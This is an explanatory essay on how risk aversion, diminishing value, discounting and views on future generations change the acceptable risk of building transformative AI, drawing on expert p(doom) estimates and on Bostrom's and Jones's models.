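# How risk-aversion assumptions change the case for AI caution

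## What is the gamble, and what can risk aversion mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change human life about as much as the industrial revolution did. It could cure most diseases, slow or stop ageing and make people far richer, but it could also kill everyone. Philosophers and economists therefore often treat the decision to build it as a gamble, and ask whether a reasonable person or government would take it.

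Whether to take the gamble depends partly on how likely the bad outcome is, which is the focus of most public argument. But two people can agree on that probability and still disagree about what to do. One might accept a one-in-ten chance of extinction to end most disease, while the other would refuse even a one-in-a-thousand chance. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers several explanations for this difference, and they do not all lead to the same policy on AI.

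The problem can be stated with three outcomes. *Doom* is human extinction caused by AI, *flourishing* is the future in which transformative AI succeeds, and the *status quo* is the future without transformative AI. Building transformative AI leads to either doom or flourishing, and not building it leads to the status quo. Other outcomes are possible (people might survive but lose control of their affairs, or the technology might disappoint), but the theories already differ on these three.

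The odds matter too, so it helps to compare two versions of the gamble with very different odds. In the *99% gamble*, building transformative AI brings a 99% chance of doom and a 1% chance of flourishing. In the *3% gamble*, the chance of doom is 3% and the chance of flourishing is 97%.

### How likely is doom?

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, said in 2025 that the chance of AI taking control from humans is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", as Fortune reported. He added that pretty much all the experts agree, though a few give estimates outside that range. The probabilities in the two gambles are close to the ends of the range.

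Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, is one of them. He told the journalist Kevin Roose that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him, according to Roose's 2025 profile, which DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. Nate Soares, the institute's president, gave extinction a probability of "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similarly conditional claim about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. Kraus (2025) quotes this condition in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds such confidence premature, because nobody yet knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals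 would win a conflict with humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds one.

At the other end, Robins (2025) estimates a 2.76% chance of catastrophe, or "p(doom)", in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, compared with 24.6% from the experts, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 0.38% figure.

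Most published figures fall in between. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, both from September 2026, collect several of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has an earlier list. Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) analyses 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
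|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | p(doom) | Scribner |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | "doom", undefined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell | 50% | "doom", undefined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Paul Christiano, former head of alignment at OpenAI | 46% | "doom", undefined | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
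| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton (August 2026) | 10–20% | p(doom) | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment researcher at Anthropic (September 2026) | over 10% | extinction within a decade | Axios |
| 1,321 AI researchers (2023) | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Kauk |

So 99% is near the extreme of opinion, but many people who build AI systems would give odds similar to those in the 3% gamble. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the survey's question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, but he thinks their answers mostly reflect what humans have written, so their agreement adds little evidence.

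The rows of the table measure different things. Some people mean extinction, others include a permanent loss of control, and many give no time frame. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 also need adjusting before they are used in a decision, because they include futures in which nobody builds transformative AI, whereas the gambles concern the chance of doom *if somebody does*. A forecaster who gives 3% overall, and a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2100, implicitly gives a 5% chance of extinction if it arrives.

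A newer survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, handles this better by asking its panel about slow and rapid progress separately. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Sudden extinction would be one such catastrophe, so the median estimate for it should be no higher than these figures, and probably much lower.

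### When is the gamble worth taking?

A *probability* is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). We can't repeat the arrival of transformative AI and count the disasters, so here a probability measures how strongly a person expects an outcome given the evidence. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Value can be measured in a natural unit, such as dollars or years of life, or in *utility*, a number that represents how good an outcome is in the judgment of the person choosing. A *utility function* assigns a utility to each outcome, and a gamble's *expected utility* is the average of these utilities, weighted by probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of how people should choose means to their ends is that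 they should pick the option with the highest expected utility.

Let doom have a utility of zero, the status quo a utility of *S*, and flourishing a larger utility of *F*. If the chance of doom is *p*, then

$$\text{expected utility of building} = p \times 0 + (1-p) \times F = (1-p)F.$$

Not building yields *S*. The two options are equally good when (1 − *p*)*F* = *S*, and solving for *p* gives the *break-even risk*:

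$$p^* = 1 - \frac{S}{F}.$$

Below that risk, expected utility favours building. Above it, expected utility favours the status quo.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If utility equals years of life, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The 99% gamble offers a 1% chance of 1,400 years, which is worth 14 years, less than the 40 people already have. The 3% gamble is worth taking because its expected value is 1,358 years.

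The formula can also be used to calculate how good flourishing must be to justify a given risk. It must be at least 100 times as good as the status quo to justify the 99% gamble, but only about 3% better to justify the 3% gamble.

Both results depend on where zero lies on the utility scale. Suppose *S* is 1 and *F* is 10, which makes the break-even risk 90%. Someone who considers extinction a positive evil, rather than just the absence of anything good, might give it a utility of −10. They would then need the fuller formula (*F* − *S*)/(*F* − *D*), where *D* is the utility of doom, and the break-even risk would drop to 45%. The result also depends on whose lives are counted. Bostrom's example takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only people who already exist. An *impersonal* view also counts the people who may come to exist later, all of whom extinction would prevent from living.

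*S* is itself an average over good and bad futures, because the status quo is not safe. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and he expects the background risk to humanity to grow with other powerful technologies. He therefore likens building superintelligence to risky surgery on a dying patient. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also saw danger from sources other than AI. The median expert attributed only about 30% of the risk of global catastrophe to AI under slow AI progress, the survey scenario closest to the status quo. A dangerous status quo lowers *S*, which raises the break-even risk, though often not by much. If flourishing is twice as good as a safe status quo, the break-even risk is 50%, and a 5% chance that the status quo also ends in extinction raises it to 52.5%.

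Another option besides "build now" and "never build" is to wait. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the chance of doom, but people go on dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to Bostrom to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They are nearly certain of doom if it is built with today's methods, so on their own view the 99% gamble might become a better one. Someone can therefore refuse to build now because of the timing, without preferring the status quo forever.

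### Three people who turn down a bet

Suppose someone offers a choice between $45 in cash and a fair coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails. The toss is worth $50 on average, but many people would still take the $45. Economists would call them all risk averse, though their reasons may be quite different. Imagine that Ann, Ben and Cara each take the cash.

Ann's reason is *diminishing value*, meaning that she cares less about each extra dollar than about the one before. The first $45 pays for things she badly wants, and the next $55 for things she could do without. Suppose her utility from a sum of money is its square root. Then $45 has a utility of about 6.7 and $100 a utility of 10, so the toss has an expected utility of only 5.

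Ben values every dollar equally, but he gives the bad outcome more weight than its probability, treating the 50% chance of nothing as if it were 60%. The toss is then worth 0.4 × $100, or $40, to him, so he prefers a guaranteed $45.

Cara follows the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She takes the guaranteed $45 in cash because she might get nothing from the coin toss.

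The three no longer agree if the chance of winning rises to 97%. Ann now takes the gamble, because its expected utility is 9.7. Ben takes it too, because he values it at $91 even if he triples the weight of the 3% chance of losing. Cara still refuses, and would refuse even at 99.999%.

A different change to the gamble distinguishes Ann from Ben. Ben values $100 about 2.2 times as much as $45, yet he turns down an even chance of $100 in favour of the $45. Ann values the prize at 2.2 times the $45 only when it rises to about $222. She then takes the gamble, because half of 2.2 is more than 1. Ann maximises expected utility, and her caution comes entirely from how she values money. Ben values every dollar equally, so his choice does not maximise expected utility.

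Philosophers disagree about whether Ben is being reasonable. Expected utility theory can explain risk aversion only in Ann's way. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the theory therefore misses preferences that many people have and are entitled to. She thinks a rational person may care about global features of a gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is, as well as about each outcome taken separately. Her alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, allows for preferences like Ben's. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists two other responses, which are to call such preferences irrational or to redescribe the outcomes until the theory fits. One might say, for instance, that Ben's "nothing" is "nothing, plus the regret of having passed up $45".

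The same difference applies to AI. Someone like Ann can keep the break-even formula and only has to estimate how much more utility a vastly longer or richer future has than a modest one. Someone like Ben has to replace the formula's probabilities with weights. Someone like Cara will treat the 99% gamble and the 3% gamble alike, because doom is the worst outcome of both, and will refuse them as long as the status quo cannot end equally badly.

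### When nobody knows the odds

Some people who would toss the fair coin for $100 will refuse to toss a bent one if nobody knows which side it favours, although they have no more reason to expect tails than heads. This dislike of unknown odds is called *ambiguity aversion*, and a person can have it without any of the attitudes of Ann, Ben or Cara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* reserves the word "risk" for choices in which people know the probabilities or hold firm beliefs about them.

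By that standard, AI hardly counts as risk. Hinton calls his own 10–20% estimate a "wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks people for avoiding a complicated question by making up a number. Yudkowsky himself objects to using p(doom), according to the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. Axios reports that people inside an AI company can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

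Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are easy to confuse in practice because both lead to caution. A government that refuses to go ahead because nobody can say whether the chance of doom is 3% or 60% might change its mind if better evidence showed it was 3%. One that would still refuse is averse to the risk itself. The 99% and 3% gambles have fixed odds, so ambiguity cannot be the reason for turning either down.

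### Taking the gamble and making it safer

Few people will ever decide whether humanity builds transformative AI, but many more can affect how dangerous it is, as researchers, voters, officials or donors. How much a reduction in the risk is worth is a separate question from whether to take the gamble. A person who would gladly accept the 3% gamble still has reason to pay to lower the risk to 2%. So does a person who would never accept it, if somebody else is going to build the technology anyway.

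A tiny reduction in the probability of extinction can save many lives in expectation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) considers a group of mathematicians who lower that probability by 0.1 percentage points. With about 8.3 billion people alive, this saves more than eight million lives in expectation, whether the risk falls from 99% to 98.9% or from 3% to 2.9%.

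## What does expected value recommend?

Someone who maximised expected dollars would have taken the coin toss that Ann, Ben and Cara turned down. Bostrom's calculation treats AI the same way, but counts expected years of life instead of dollars. The status quo is worth 40 years, the 99% gamble 14 and the 3% gamble 1,358. The gamble breaks even with the status quo at a risk of about 97%. Taking the 3% gamble remains the better choice under almost any change to his assumptions, but the case for rejecting the 99% gamble depends more heavily on them.

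### Now or never

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a worldwide life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. He bases the 1,400 years on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05–0.08% a year. Someone who never aged and had a 0.07% chance of dying each year would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

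Dividing 1 by the death rate also gives a general formula. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate with it, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ measure how good a year of life is in each case. The rest of a person's life is then worth $q_0/m_0$ in the status quo and $q_1/m_1$ if superintelligence succeeds. Building it now, rather than never, has the higher expected value if the chance of doom *p* satisfies

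$$p < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

If life is equally good either way, the limit is 97.1%. It rises to 98.6% if life with superintelligence is twice as good as life now, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good. The 99% gamble becomes worth taking once life afterwards is about 2.9 times as good, because 14 such years are worth more than 40 ordinary ones. Anyone who expects superintelligence to end illness and poverty as well as ageing might well accept the 2.9 figure.

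Less optimistic assumptions greatly lower the break-even risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the break-even risk would be 33%. The 3% gamble would still be worth taking if superintelligence added only about 15 months.

Impatience also lowers the break-even risk. Bostrom's middle *discount rate* is 3%, which means that a year of life counts for about 3% less for each year a person has to wait for it. This is equivalent to adding 0.03 to both death rates. The status quo shrinks from 40 years to the equivalent of 18, but the 1,400 years shrink to 33 because most of them are too far away to count for much. The break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%, so the 97% figure depends heavily on valuing distant years of life as much as near ones.

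### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the chance of doom by a fixed fraction *g* every year. If the chance starts at $p_0$, it is $p_0e^{-rt}$ after *t* years, where $r = -\ln(1-g)$ is the continuous version of the yearly fall. With life equally good before and after, the number of years that a person alive today can expect to live is

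$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-p_0e^{-rt}\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the number of years they can expect to live before the launch. For a short wait it is slightly less than *t*, because some people die on the way. The second term is the number of years they can expect afterwards, and it has three factors:

- $e^{-m_0t}$ is the chance of surviving until the launch, which falls as the wait gets longer.
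- $1-p_0e^{-rt}$ is the chance that the launch does not cause doom, which rises.
- $1/m_1$ is the 1,400 years that follow a success.

The best launch time is where the gain from a safer launch exactly offsets the loss from people dying first. Setting the derivative of $E(t)$ to zero gives

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right).$$

If this comes out negative, the best time is now. The formula is easier to understand as a threshold. It is best to launch as soon as the chance of doom is no higher than

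$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

Suppose the chance of doom is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or about 19%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. The first year of waiting is clearly worthwhile, because it cuts the risk by five percentage points while 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes. After 9.4 years, another year would cut the risk by only about two points, which no longer makes up for the deaths. An immediate launch would give people 700 more years on average. Launching after 9.4 years would give them about 910, even though a fifth of those now alive would die before the launch.

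A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but does not change the threshold. If the risk of the 99% gamble also falls by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait 15.9 years and then launch at the same 19% risk. That plan is worth about 780 years, compared with 14 for launching now and 40 for never launching. Under the same assumption, there is no reason to delay the 3% gamble.

The table gives the threshold and the best wait for other rates of progress. The waits from 50% and 99% are Bostrom's, and those from 3% follow from his formula.

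| Yearly fall in chance of doom | Launch at or below | Wait from 3% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | none | none | forever |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 9.4 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | none | 3.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 5.5 months | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 4.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

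Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further delay gains little. The longest waits are recommended at intermediate rates, when research reduces the risk enough to justify waiting but takes years to do so. Waiting is worthwhile at much slower rates of progress when the initial risk is 99% than when it is 50%, because an immediate launch at 99% has so little expected value.

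Once waiting is possible, how good the future would be has little effect on how much risk is acceptable. In the now-or-never choice, a good enough future justifies any risk short of certainty. But if the risk falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. A better future makes it more important to live long enough to see it, but also more important not to ruin it, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

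Discounting usually lengthens the wait. In the worked example, a discount rate of 3% a year raises it from 9.4 years to 11.3. At the same rate, the wait falls to 6.7 years if life after superintelligence is twice as good, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

The ordinary death rate matters more. If better medicine halved it without help from superintelligence, the threshold in the example would drop to 10% and the best wait would be about 15 years. A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where Bostrom also posted the paper, complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, although he admits they could delay the best launch date considerably. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

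A constant rate of safety progress is also unrealistic. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much faster once they have a finished system to study, and then to run into diminishing returns. When he builds this into the model (along with discounting and a mild form of diminishing value), the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after the system exists but before its full release. In some scenarios it is even worth hurrying through the earlier stages to reach that point. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, the best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than to set a date in advance.

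In these models, waiting is harmful mostly because people die of old age and disease in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a different harm, the danger from existing AI systems while a lab pauses development. In its model, an extra month of research is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from later development by more than the danger during that month. The simplest version assumes that the lab then continues exactly as it would have without the delay. In practice, computing power keeps growing, so a lab that pauses has more of it when it resumes.

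### Adding future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about delay when he counted everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that advanced technology could one day support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so that every year of delay wastes a vast amount of potential happiness. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should maximise safety rather than speed.

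Suppose a successful civilisation would flourish for a billion years. Delaying it by one year loses about a billionth of that future, while lowering the chance of doom by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it. One percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years, provided that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how people use this reasoning to defend a delay. They accept that people alive today would die sooner and suffer longer, but regard this as negligible next to the loss of all future generations. The post disputes that the argument is utilitarian. Much depends on giving doom a value of zero, and a utilitarian might refuse to do that if they thought AIs could have good lives.

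The same launch-time formula works for both views, but with different death rates. On the person-affecting view, the rate is 2.5% a year, the rate at which individuals die. On the impersonal view, new people replace those who die, so the rate is the yearly chance that humanity ends. Suppose that chance is 0.1% without superintelligence, and that the future after a success is so long that losing a few decades makes no difference. If the chance of doom from launching falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when that chance reaches 0.9%, rather than 19% as on the person-affecting view. The wait is 38 years from a starting risk of 50%, and 44 years from 99%. Even the 3% gamble is worth postponing for 11 years, although someone who counts only existing people would take it today.

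The impersonal view could favour even the 99% gamble if the choice were now or never, so it is not always the more cautious view. At a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the status quo lasts 1,000 years on average, while a 1% chance of a billion years has an expected value of ten million years. (Whether such a small chance of such a large benefit should decide the matter is a separate question.) The impersonal view favours patience when waiting is possible because, on that view, little is lost by waiting. Both views use expected value, but they disagree about whose lives to count.

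### Should only existing people count?

Many readers of the 2026 paper rejected its person-affecting premise. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that ordinary people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that AI might make the world easier to understand. He admitted that the wish for the world not to end belongs to the impersonal analysis, which he had set aside for future work.

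That is a large concession, because the wish is widespread and the effects of concern for parents don't cancel it. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar point in *Full speed ahead!*. He suggests that the average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%. He has no survey to back this up. Even so, a calculation that counts only years of life can't account for such an answer unless we assume that people are wrong about what they want. Häggström considers that paternalistic, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

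Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, criticized the premise more harshly, comparing it to the outlook of someone who does not mind killing other people to stay alive, which he called "deeply sociopathic". He also argued that it would have led earlier generations to stake everything on remote chances of immortality, and that they would probably have gone extinct. Another commenter thought the charge of selfishness was unfair because many committed altruists hold person-affecting views, and because it is not obvious that creating new happy people is a kindness to anyone when existing people are suffering.

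In his defence, Bostrom said that he does not hold the view, or at least would not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each plausible moral theory is represented, and that it is useful to work out what each theory implies. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, because they spend far more on present amenities than on nuclear waste or climate change and leave their debts to later generations. Habryka accepted that governments do not weigh everyone equally, but replied that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He seems right, because future people have no weight in the model, and evidence that most people give them a little weight counts against it.

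Critics also objected to how the paper might influence policy. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery analogy and the slogan about harbours in support of going faster, without their assumptions, and Bostrom conceded this was plausible. Häggström calls the passage that restricts the analysis to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the recommendations that others will draw from the paper. Bostrom does state plainly that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives. A badly run pause might move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban. In the LessWrong discussion, he also denied that the now-or-never model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. The model shows only that, on its assumptions, life expectancy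 would rise if the risk were below 97%.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, defends counting only the near term on different grounds. It argues that people can reliably predict only short-term consequences, so it would be wrong to impose definite harms on people alive today for speculative benefits that may take billions of years to arrive. This argument has some force against precise claims about galaxies full of happy people, but much less against concern about extinction. As Habryka pointed out in the discussion of Bostrom's paper, extinction is one of the few events whose distant consequences are easy to predict, since there would be no people left.

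The best launch date can change even without astronomical numbers. One LessWrong commenter recalculated Bostrom's results for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the chance of doom starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and expect to live another 1,120 years. The more generous people would wait 11 years and expect to live about 1,008. The chance of doom at launch would then be about 6%, compared with 19% after eight months. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considered, although the commenter noted that the sacrifice is pointless if safety research makes no progress.

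## What changes if good outcomes have diminishing value?

If value is measured in years of life, a 1,400-year life is exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. But someone like Ann might value each extra year, or each addition to the wealth that AI could bring, less than the one before. The break-even formula would still apply, but flourishing would no longer be so many times better than the status quo, so she would accept less risk.

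How much diminishing value lowers the acceptable risk from AI depends on what AI provides. The economist Charles Jones (2023) found in *The A.I. Dilemma* that if AI only makes people richer, diminishing value can cut the acceptable risk from about a third to 2%. The acceptable risk rises again if AI also lets people live longer. Bostrom found that realistic amounts of diminishing value in years of life barely affect his conclusions.

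### What is another year worth?

Jones, whose working paper *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, measures living standards by *consumption*, the goods and services a person uses in a year. He gives a year with consumption *c* the utility

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

or $\bar u+\ln c$ when γ is exactly 1, a case called *log utility*. The number γ (gamma) is the *curvature*, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes half as useful to them when γ is 1, a quarter as useful when γ is 2, and an eighth as useful when γ is 3.

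The other number, $\bar u$, sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones gives death a utility of zero and works out $\bar u$ from the *value of a statistical life*, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying, scaled up to a whole life. If they will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, for example, the value is $10 million. That is roughly the figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, so each year of life is worth about $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year.

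Let *c* be consumption, with today's level set to 1. When γ is 2, the utility of a year is $\bar u - 1/c$, and $\bar u$ has to be 7 for a year of life today to be worth 6. Doubling consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9. Utility never reaches 7, however much consumption grows, because 1/*c* is always positive. Utility has a ceiling like this whenever γ is greater than 1. Log utility has no ceiling, though it rises very slowly.

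The break-even formula shows how much the ceiling matters. Suppose that AI would permanently raise everyone's consumption and do nothing else, and that consumption would otherwise stay where it is. Jones's utility functions then imply these break-even risks:

| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 55-fold | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinite | 100% | 14% | 8% |

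The three curvatures give similar answers for a doubling of consumption and completely different ones for unlimited wealth.

### How many years of fast growth?

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but every year of using it adds a 1% risk of doom. A planner chooses how many years to use AI before switching it off for good, aiming to maximise everyone's expected utility. The model assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, which keeps the mathematics simple.

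One more year of AI brings a 10% gain in consumption and a 1% chance of losing everything. It is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. The ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. (For the same reason, poorer people have more to gain from the gamble.)

With log utility, the ratio is 6 + ln *c*, which reaches ten when consumption has grown 55-fold. The planner switches the AI off at that point, after 40 years and an accumulated 33% risk of doom. When γ is 2, the ratio is 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has grown by only 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the accumulated risk is 4%. When γ is 3, the planner switches the AI off after 2.4 years, when consumption has grown by 27% and the accumulated risk is 2%.

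The planner would choose to stop at these risks, which are lower than the highest risk the planner would accept. With log utility, the planner would accept a 40% risk for a 55-fold rise in consumption if the only alternative were no rise at all.

The results are also sensitive to the assumed risk. If AI adds a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, the planner should stop using it when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth six times that, so the planner never starts, even with log utility. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up", and without knowing which is closer to the truth, a reader can't use this model to decide whether to use AI for 40 years or not at all.

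### A single gamble

A second model, much closer to the 99% and 3% gambles, avoids this difficulty by calculating the largest one-time risk worth taking. Jones (2025) calls this "the Oppenheimer question" in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, a talk mainly about safety spending. In the model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after an adjustment for births. Successful AI brings either 10% growth or, in the extreme case, infinite consumption immediately. It may also halve the death rate.

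The table gives the break-even risks in the 2023 paper. The first row is very close to log utility.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The 7.1% can be worked out by hand. When γ is 2, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and more consumption can't raise that above 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, the break-even risk for infinite consumption would be 1 − 6/7, or 1/7.

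But people would get richer without AI too. The gap between their utility and the ceiling is 1/*c*, so it shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows. Later years also count for 2% less each year, 1% because of discounting and 1% because of deaths. The total value of closing the gap is therefore 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25. It would be 1/0.02, or 50, if the gap stayed the same size. Ordinary growth thus halves what AI can add, and the break-even risk is

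$$\frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{14}\approx 7.1\%.$$

The same calculation explains why growth of 10% a year is nearly as good as infinite consumption. Within a few decades, it would provide most of the benefit that infinite consumption could. Everyone would be "as rich as Bill Gates", as Jones said in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024).

If AI brings only wealth, a planner with a γ of 2 should take the 3% gamble, and one with a γ of 3 should refuse it even for infinite consumption. Neither should take the 99% gamble. With a γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption has infinite utility and justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing and says much of the economics literature also concentrates on values above 1.

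### Longer lives

Halving the death rate matters far more to a planner with a γ of 2 or 3 than infinite wealth. Extra consumption makes each year only slightly better, because there is a ceiling on how good a year can be. The model doesn't cap the value of extra years, so a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from discounting.

In the example with a γ of 2, the status quo has a total value of 325, which is the 350 from living at the ceiling minus the gap of 25. Halving the death rate lowers the rate at which later years lose value from 2% to 1.5%. Life at the ceiling is then worth 7/0.015, or about 467, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/467, or 30%. Most of that 30% comes from the lower death rate. If AI halved the death rate but left economic growth at 2%, the break-even risk would still be about 26%.

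As γ increases, the figure approaches 25%, or 1 − 1.5/2, because wealth stops mattering and only discounting and the death rate remain. Jones explains that longer lives and the risk of doom are "in the same units", because dying of cancer is as bad for a person as being killed by AI. Bostrom uses a death rate of 1 in 1,400 a year, which is a much larger reduction than halving. If successful AI achieved that rate, the break-even risk for infinite consumption with a γ of 2 would be about 50%.

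Caring more about the distant future has opposite effects depending on whether AI lengthens lives. Suppose it doesn't, and the planner lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. (The rate can be negative because it includes the adjustment for births.) The break-even risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ is 3. As the combined rate of discounting and death approaches zero, so does the break-even risk, because people in the status quo would eventually become rich anyway, and the planner would be risking an endless future just to make them rich sooner.

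If AI does halve the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the break-even risk to 91% for both values of γ. Near log utility it reaches 99.2%, which is just enough to justify the 99% gamble. But this result depends on the odd assumption that the birth rate stays the same while the death rate falls. The population then grows faster for ever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives enormous weight to the extra people. Jones also describes a world in which a fixed number of people are born each year, where doubling their lifespans justifies a risk of at most 50%.

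In his 2025 talk, Jones said that halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk even if society does not discount the future at all. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version of the model that explains this result by separating the rate at which people discount their own future from the rate at which society discounts later generations. If people still discount their own lives by 1% a year, doubling a life expectancy of 100 years is worth a 25% risk however much society cares about later generations. The same medical advance could therefore justify a risk of 25%, 50% or 91%, depending mostly on how the planner treats future people and very little on γ.

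### Extensions and objections

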